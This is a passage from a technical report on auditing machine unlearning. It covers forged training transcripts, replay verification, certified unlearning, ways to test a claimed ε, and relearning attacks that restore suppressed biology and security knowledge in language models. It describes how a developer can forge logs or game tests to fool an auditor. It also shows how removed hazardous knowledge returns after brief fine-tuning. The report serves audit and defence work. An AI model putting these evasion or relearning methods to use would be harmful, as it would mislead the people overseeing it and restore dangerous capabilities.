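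Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used forged transcripts to contest the results of membership inference tests, which estimate from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given record. They counted a forgery as successful if the forged model stayed close to the original and the tests gave the same answers for both. By this measure, they could forge a transcript denying the use of at least 98.8 percent of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10. The method fails for unusual records because the remaining data contain nothing that would give a similar update, so it would be harder to deny training on a distinctive document than on one that resembles many others.

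Forging also takes computation. Kong and colleagues tried 200 candidates per step. If the publisher's 5,000 documents fell in 5,000 different steps of a million-step run, testing 200 candidates at each of those steps would take a million gradient computations, about as many as the whole run. A developer might still do it, because honest retraining could change the model's behaviour in ways customers notice.

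### Forged and honest errors compared

A forged transcript passes only if the verifier mistakes its errors for hardware noise. Baluta and colleagues proved that the existing methods cannot forge the models and datasets in earlier studies with zero error. The strict verifier described earlier, who accepts no mismatch, would therefore catch them. Suliman and colleagues asked what happens when the verifier has to allow for some noise. They measured honest and forged errors on four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights:

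| Share of the minibatch replaced | Number format | Forging error relative to the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times |
| All | bfloat16 | About 100 times |
| One example in 2,000 | 32-bit | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | As low as 1 to 10 times |

Replacing one example is easier because the rest of the minibatch stays the same. It is easiest when the model already predicts that example well, since the example then has a small gradient and contributes little to the update. Early in training, most gradients are large and substitutes are hard to find. A forger has to replace the example every time it appears, and in a run with 20 passes through the data, some of those appearances come early. A verifier who knows from the original commitment which steps contained the example can check those steps directly.

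Whether a replay can expose a forgery depends as much on the hardware as on the forgery. In a replay on the same GPU, the errors from Thudi and colleagues' forgeries would be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the honest LeNet errors given earlier. But a deterministic replay on a different GPU has an honest error of 10⁻⁶, and the best forgeries' errors would be no larger than that. This comparison is rough because the two teams' experiments differed in their details.

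Better forgeries may exist. Suliman and colleagues prove that no two different examples can give a simple fully connected network exactly the same gradient when each minibatch holds a single example. For larger minibatches, the infinitely many exact substitutes mentioned earlier are certain to exist if

d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

where d is the number of inputs, b the size of the minibatch and d₁ the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. With 784 pixels, 32 images and 8 neurons, the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528. They built a substitute for this case with an error of about 10⁻⁷, though without restricting its pixels to valid values. The condition can hold only if the minibatch has more examples than the layer has neurons. With 100 images and 100 neurons it fails, and the theorem no longer promises a substitute.

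Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, bound the fraction of all possible data points that would give a gradient within ε of the target. Under certain conditions on the model, this fraction shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, halving ε makes the bound about 1,000 times smaller. They infer that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. An important exception is a near-copy of the removed record, which gives nearly the same gradient but looks ordinary.

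A tolerance of zero would not stop every version of the attack either. Kong and colleagues train on the substitute minibatches and record the resulting weights instead of keeping the old checkpoints. Every step in this log was actually run, so an exact replay should match it, even though the forger chose the minibatches to imitate the removed record. Thudi and colleagues foresaw this when they wrote that verifying each computation does not stop a developer from computing with forged examples.

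The verifier can close this gap by preventing the developer from choosing minibatches. It can use filtered replay, where the original order determines every new minibatch, or the random selection that Wang and colleagues propose. Neither method helps against near-copies, which Wang and colleagues call gradient replicas, because a replica left in the data will end up in some minibatch whatever the order.

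Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor can check only the procedure. The results of Baluta, Suliman and their colleagues narrow that conclusion but don't overturn it. A careful verifier can detect the known forgeries that keep the old checkpoints, at least on small networks. It can rule out the others only by checking how the developer chose the data, which is part of the procedure. No one has proved that approximate forging must fail, and none of these experiments used a large language model.

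### Removing records and removing knowledge

If every check passes, the audit establishes that the listed records had no influence on the new weights. This is the data claim from the start of the report, and exact unlearning can support it more directly than any other method. However, the audit covers only the listed records, and the publisher may care about what information the model contains.

A retrained model can still quote passages from the publisher's documents that it learned from reviews. If one of the documents is a novel, the model may also name its characters and retell its plot, which it could have learned from encyclopedia articles and students' essays that were never on the list.

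Thudi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. Two friends have lent the builder identical bricks, and the one whose brick is in the castle asks for a brick back. The builder could hand over the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle untouched. Whether that counts as returning the brick depends on whether the friend wanted that particular brick or wanted the castle to do without it. Similarly, a person who withdraws consent to the use of a file is concerned with that particular file, while someone who wants a false accusation removed wants the model to stop repeating it, wherever it learned it.

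Tests of behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. After the exact replay on Llama 3.2 1B, Abdullah X compared the model's answers before and after removing the 400 question-and-answer pairs. The pairs were about invented authors, so the model could hardly have learned the facts elsewhere. On a scale from 0 (identical score distributions) to 1 (completely separate ones), the two versions differed by only 0.015. Both differed by about 0.21 from another developer's model that had never trained on the pairs. Anyone who judged by the answers alone might have concluded that the developer had removed nothing, although the replay matched its reference bit for bit. The model may have learned little from the pairs, since the learning rate was very low. Abdullah X did not test the model before the training and draws no conclusion about forgetting.

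Removing knowledge by retraining would require a list of every document that conveys it. The list might be short for a private person's address, but for a method of making a dangerous chemical it could include textbooks, patents and forum posts, and the model might work out a missing step from general chemistry. A developer could use a classifier to select the documents, and an auditor could replay that selection as well as the training. The auditor could then confirm that the developer had removed everything the classifier flagged, but the model could still learn the method from any document the classifier missed.

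## Why a faithful replay of approximate unlearning does not show removal

A verifier can afford to replay the whole of a short approximate unlearning run. Suppose it does so and every bit matches. The replay has then established one equation:

w_new = U(w_old, F, R, s)

Here w_old and w_new are the weights before and after the run, F is the forget set, R is the other data the run used, s is the random seed, and U is the procedure the developer declared. The publisher wants to know whether w_new still holds the information in F. The equation does not establish this property of the new weights. The verifier also needs the premise that U removes the information when applied to a model and a forget set like these. Replay cannot support this premise, because running U a second time gives the same weights whether or not U removes the information.

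In the extreme case, an unlearning procedure with a learning rate of zero can be replayed perfectly but removes nothing from the model. Each step computes a gradient, multiplies it by zero and leaves the weights unchanged. The replay matches even on different hardware, because zero times a slightly different gradient is still zero.

A verifier who read the settings would notice the zero, but real procedures can fail less visibly. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied twelve published methods to Llama-3.1-8B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Three of the methods ran but changed almost nothing, and the model's accuracy on questions about these topics fell by less than 1 percent of its original value. Another method changed this model substantially but had almost no effect on the larger Qwen3-32B. The missing premise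 is therefore about U as applied to a particular model and forget set, with particular settings.

A small change does not always mean failure, though. Abdullah X's exact replay also left the model's answers almost unchanged.

### What the training objective asks for

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method for language models. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training step:

w′ = w + η · ∇L(w, x)

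Suppose the one-weight model has a weight of 0.47, the learning rate is 0.1 and a document's gradient is 0.2. Ordinary training would move the weight to 0.45. Gradient ascent moves it to 0.49, which raises the loss on the document.

Gradient ascent's only objective is to raise the model's loss on the data to be forgotten. It does not require the weights to approach those of a retrained model, and it has no stopping point because the loss has no upper limit. In Ataee and Triantafillou's test, ascent raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly it predicts text, about a thousandfold on unrelated Wikipedia text. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) explain in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that some later methods treat the unwanted answer as a dispreferred response and use a bounded objective, which prevents this unlimited growth.

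Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations, the intermediate values a network computes between its input and its answer. Its loss has two terms:

L = ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h is the activations at a chosen layer of the model being altered, h₀ is the activations at the same layer of the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are settings. The first term pushes the activations for forget-set text x_F towards a meaningless point. The second keeps the activations for other text x_R close to their original values. A model can make both terms small by learning to recognize the topic and scramble its activations when it comes up, while most of the weights that encode the facts stay intact.

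### Procedures with a theorem behind them

Certified unlearning is meant to supply the missing premise by proof. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, use the standard definition. Let A be the original training algorithm and D the full dataset. U is an (ε, δ)-unlearning procedure for A if there is a reference algorithm Ā, which never sees the forget set, such that for every forget set F and every set O of possible models

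Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(D without F) ∈ O] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. In Dolgova and Stich's version, the reference algorithm retrains without F and then applies the same unlearning procedure to the result.

To see what ε means, set δ to zero. Suppose an observer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have come from U or from the reference algorithm, and then examines the model. Suppose also that the reference algorithm has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that completes a certain sentence from the publisher's documents.

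| ε | e^ε | Observer's greatest possible confidence that U produced the model | Greatest chance that U's model completes the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1 the documents have left almost no usable trace, while at ε = 5 the theorem rules out almost nothing. The definition also doesn't require the model to be useful, so replacing the old weights with random ones achieves ε = 0.

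The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- **Shape of the loss.** Most of the proofs need a convex loss or a single best set of weights, and neural networks have neither. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes newer methods for networks that also try to avoid restrictive smoothness assumptions.
- **Clipping.** The procedure has to shorten gradients, and often the weights themselves, whenever they exceed a set length.
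- **Noise.** It has to add random numbers from a bell curve that is wide enough for the promised ε.
- **Batches.** The proof for one method, rewind-to-delete, covers only training in which every step uses the whole dataset.
- **Closeness.** Some guarantees assume that the original and retrained models lie within a certain distance of each other. Dolgova and Stich estimate this distance from experiments instead of proving it.

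Replay is useful here because it can confirm that the developer clipped the gradients, added noise of the declared size and ran the required number of steps. If the theorem's other assumptions also hold, its guarantee applies to the run.

The difficulty is keeping the model useful. Noisy fine-tuning, one of the few certified methods for neural networks, trains only on the retained data and takes steps of this form:

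wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γ · (clip(gₜ) + λwₜ) + ξₜ₊₁

The learning rate is γ, the term λwₜ shrinks the weights slightly, and ξ is noise with a spread of σ in every weight. In a model with d weights, the noise at each step has a length of about σ√d, which is about 89,000σ for eight billion weights, while clipping limits the gradient to the same maximum length however large the model is. When Dolgova and Stich ran this method on a small image classifier, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent, and 300 further training steps did not restore it. Their variant adds noise to one block of weights at a time, which keeps the guarantee and prevents much of the accuracy loss.

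They also explain why a guarantee that holds for any starting weights conflicts with speed. Under such a guarantee, starting from random weights must give a model about as good as starting from the trained one. If the procedure were both quick and accurate, it would be a quick way to train a model from scratch, and nobody would need to unlearn. The closeness assumption avoids this problem, but the verifier then has to check that assumption too.

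### Who draws the noise and who sees it

Certified unlearning depends on noise that the observer does not know, but an exact replay needs the seed that generated the noise. Suppose a method adds noise once, at the end, and the released weight is 0.52. Anyone with the seed can compute that the noise was 0.05 and recover the weight before noise, 0.47. If the method adds noise at every step, someone with the seed and the retained data can run the method from two candidate starting models and see which one reproduces the released weights. In both cases, ε no longer limits what that person can infer.

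A verifier who replays the run already holds the old weights, so showing it the seed reveals little more. But publishing the full transcript would be a mistake. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that two certified methods keep their guarantees when an adversary knows the initial weights and the data order, provided the other randomness stays hidden. The developer should therefore use one seed for the data order, which it can reveal, and another for the noise. The GPT-2 paper proposed deriving a single seed from the hashes of the training data as a defence against rewritten data lists, but anyone with those hashes could then reconstruct the noise.

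Another problem is that a developer who chooses the noise seed could try a thousand seeds and keep the one that leaves the most knowledge of the documents in place. That run would replay perfectly, but the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that nobody selected the noise. *VDDP* (2025), on proofs for randomized privacy methods, makes the general point that the usual standard of proof is too weak when a computation has many valid outputs. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) warns that a dishonest publisher of statistics could use noise as "a convenient smokescreen", and combines private with public randomness to prevent this.

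In a simple scheme of this kind, the developer commits to secret bits, say 0110, and a public beacon then publishes 1011. The run uses 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. The developer could not have predicted this result, and outsiders cannot compute it without the secret bits. Like random audits, this scheme needs the rule against unregistered retries. The developer can then have the noise checked without publishing it, through either a zero-knowledge proof or an auditor bound to secrecy.

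*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol with committed noise for differential privacy, and shows that it extends to unlearning. Certified unlearning borrows its definition from differential privacy. The verifier checks that the gradient at each reported solution is close to zero, without replaying the training. This takes far fewer gradient computations than finding the solution. For a simple classifier on a dataset the size of MNIST, verification took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The protocol needs a convex loss, so it does not yet apply to language models.

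### Testing a claimed ε

Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured how far procedures fall short of the definition. Their auditor divides the candidate images into small batches and, in each run, puts a random half of the batches into the training data. The procedure trains a model and then unlearns that half. The auditor sees only the final model and guesses which batches were in its training data. After good unlearning, the guesses should be hardly better than chance. If they are much better, the auditor can put a lower bound on the true ε with 95 percent confidence.

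They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and a small text model on Shakespeare's plays. These are the lower bounds on ε, with the CIFAR-100 forget set chosen at random:

| Procedure | Does a proof cover this use? | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | Yes | about 0 | not tested |
| Hessian-based update | No, the proof needs a convex loss | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Ascent on the forget set | No proof exists | 79.5 | 0.17 |
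| Further training on retained data only | No proof exists | 81.5 | 16.06 |

The Hessian-based method uses second derivatives of the loss to estimate where retraining would have ended, moves the model's parameters there and adds noise. An ε of 142.5 allows the probabilities that unlearning and retraining produce a given set of models to differ by a factor of about 10⁶², which is no protection. A replay of that run would have confirmed that the developer carried out a certified algorithm correctly, but the certificate would still have been void because it assumes a convex loss and the network's loss is not convex.

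Ascent scored 79.5 on one task and 0.17 on the other, so a procedure's good result on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

A low bound is weaker evidence than a high one. For noisy fine-tuning, the auditor found a lower bound of about zero even when the settings guaranteed no better than ε = 100,000, so the test may be too weak to detect leaks there. On a convex problem with a single weight and a guaranteed ε of 10, the better of two auditors found a lower bound of 2.5. Bell and colleagues also prove that a dishonest trainer can hide a privacy violation that only the holder of a secret key can trigger, and that outside testing would not expose it. Auditing each of the three uncertified procedures also took 50 calibration runs and ten test runs, each including training from scratch, and nobody could do that for a frontier model.

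### Knowledge that came back

Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that certified methods scale poorly to very large models. For language models, the premise that U removes knowledge therefore depends on experiments, and recent experiments mostly provide evidence against it.

Many unlearning studies use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-8B, which answered 64.8 percent of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 38.9 percent after gradient ascent. Training small added matrices on 100 held-out examples from the same field brought the model back to 61.0 percent after 25 steps, recovering 85 percent of the lost accuracy, and to 64.5 percent after 100 steps. With the paper's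 own, more careful unlearning method, the model was at 58.4 percent after the same 100 steps.

Ataee and Triantafillou briefly retrained eleven of their twelve altered models. The five models that had lost some of the unwanted knowledge without being wrecked regained between 6 and 30 percentage points, with the RMU model regaining 27. Three others regained about one point at most, but only because unlearning had already destroyed their general abilities. Gradient ascent was one of the methods that did this, although in the Qwen3-8B experiment it left the model intact enough to recover. The remaining three models had not been changed by unlearning in the first place.

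When a model recovers its biology score after further training on biology, that training may have taught it the subject again. But a hundred examples cannot contain the answers to a whole benchmark, so such a fast recovery suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Recovery after training on other material is stronger evidence. In one experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel regained forgotten text after training on descriptions of the characters. In another, training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on one WMDP subject restored knowledge of another, but that training on wholly irrelevant text did not. Related text thus restores knowledge quite reliably, while the results for unrelated text are mixed.

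*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that existing unlearning methods mainly alter the dominant directions in a model's activations, and that further training easily reverses those changes. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies much smaller networks that had learned logical clauses, and finds that unrelated training moved the weights almost straight back along the path of the erasure.

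Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for the forgotten information directly. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. They tested Llama models on TOFU, a collection of facts about 200 invented authors, and on MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter material. The probe still worked after all the major unlearning methods they tried, even when the usual scores suggested success. Information shared by the models before and after unlearning also correlated with vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data. However, a probe can succeed because the forget set differs in content from the texts it is compared with, so a verifier should also run the probe on a model that never saw the forget set, if one is available.

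### Models that never saw the text

If the knowledge survives unlearning because the model once learned it, it should be harder to add to a model that was never trained on the relevant text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that mentioned at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, with no visible loss of other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best modifications made after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those modifications but did not affect the filtered models.

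They also found that WMDP can be gamed by always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46 percent on the biology questions. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scored lower than this, at 38.9 percent, on the usual version of the test, so a model's score on that version may reflect how it handles the format as much as what it knows. They used stricter versions of the test.

Filtering has limits of its own. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still answer dangerous questions when the relevant paper was in front of them, and no defence they tried survived a combination of further training and supplied text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found much less resistance in models of up to a billion weights. They filtered out medical documents and counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For the largest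 model, the results were:

| Method | Tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering, with gradient ascent throughout training | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

A hundred thousand tokens is far fewer than the 300 million in the other study. The difference probably comes partly from the measure, since a model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it can answer hard questions about them.

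The last row of the table shows a difference between the data claim and the removal claim that is awkward for the publisher. The model most resistant to relearning was trained on some of the forbidden documents throughout, in order to suppress them. A developer who used this method on the publisher's documents might produce the model least able to relearn them, but its transcript would correctly show that it had been trained on them.

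*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another option, in which the developer confines the unwanted knowledge to a small group of weights during training and deletes those weights before release. A replay could confirm the deletion, but not that all the unwanted knowledge had stayed in those weights, which again depends on the method.

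### What process evidence still excludes

Someone who favours checking the process can accept all these results. Thudi and colleagues require that an unlearning procedure be able to remove a data point's effect, and that the developer give auditable evidence of having carried it out. The recovery experiments concern the first requirement. Without replay, the publisher has only the developer's word that the second is met, and a method's excellent published results don't help the publisher if the developer ran something else.

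Replay would expose some ordinary failures in which the run doesn't match the declared procedure and data. A careless engineer might point the script at an empty folder or load the wrong checkpoint. A company might stop after ten of the 300 declared steps because customers had noticed the model getting worse, and report the run as complete. It might also add an undeclared round of training on the questions that auditors usually ask.

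Behavioural tests alone can miss such conduct. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider can make a model pass output-based tests without changing its internal representations. If the provider had declared a real unlearning procedure, the model's weights would not match those produced by the replay.

The declared method may itself keep the original model in use. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and found none that forgot well, kept the model's other abilities, hid which data had been removed and gave the provider evidence of the deletion. Their remedy adds a filter at the point of answering: the original model drafts a reply, and the system rejects it if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. With this filter, scores for forgetting come close to those of a retrained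 model. A developer could document this procedure honestly and pass both a full replay and the behavioural tests while the original weights still drafted every reply.

A verifier that has matched the delivered weights to the end of a replayed run can then attack those weights. The 100-step attack on Qwen3-8B needed a single GPU, so it adds little work to an audit. If the knowledge returns after 25 steps, the removal claim is seriously in doubt, whatever the transcript records. If it doesn't return, the verifier knows only that the model resists that attack for that long, and still has to check that the model otherwise works properly.
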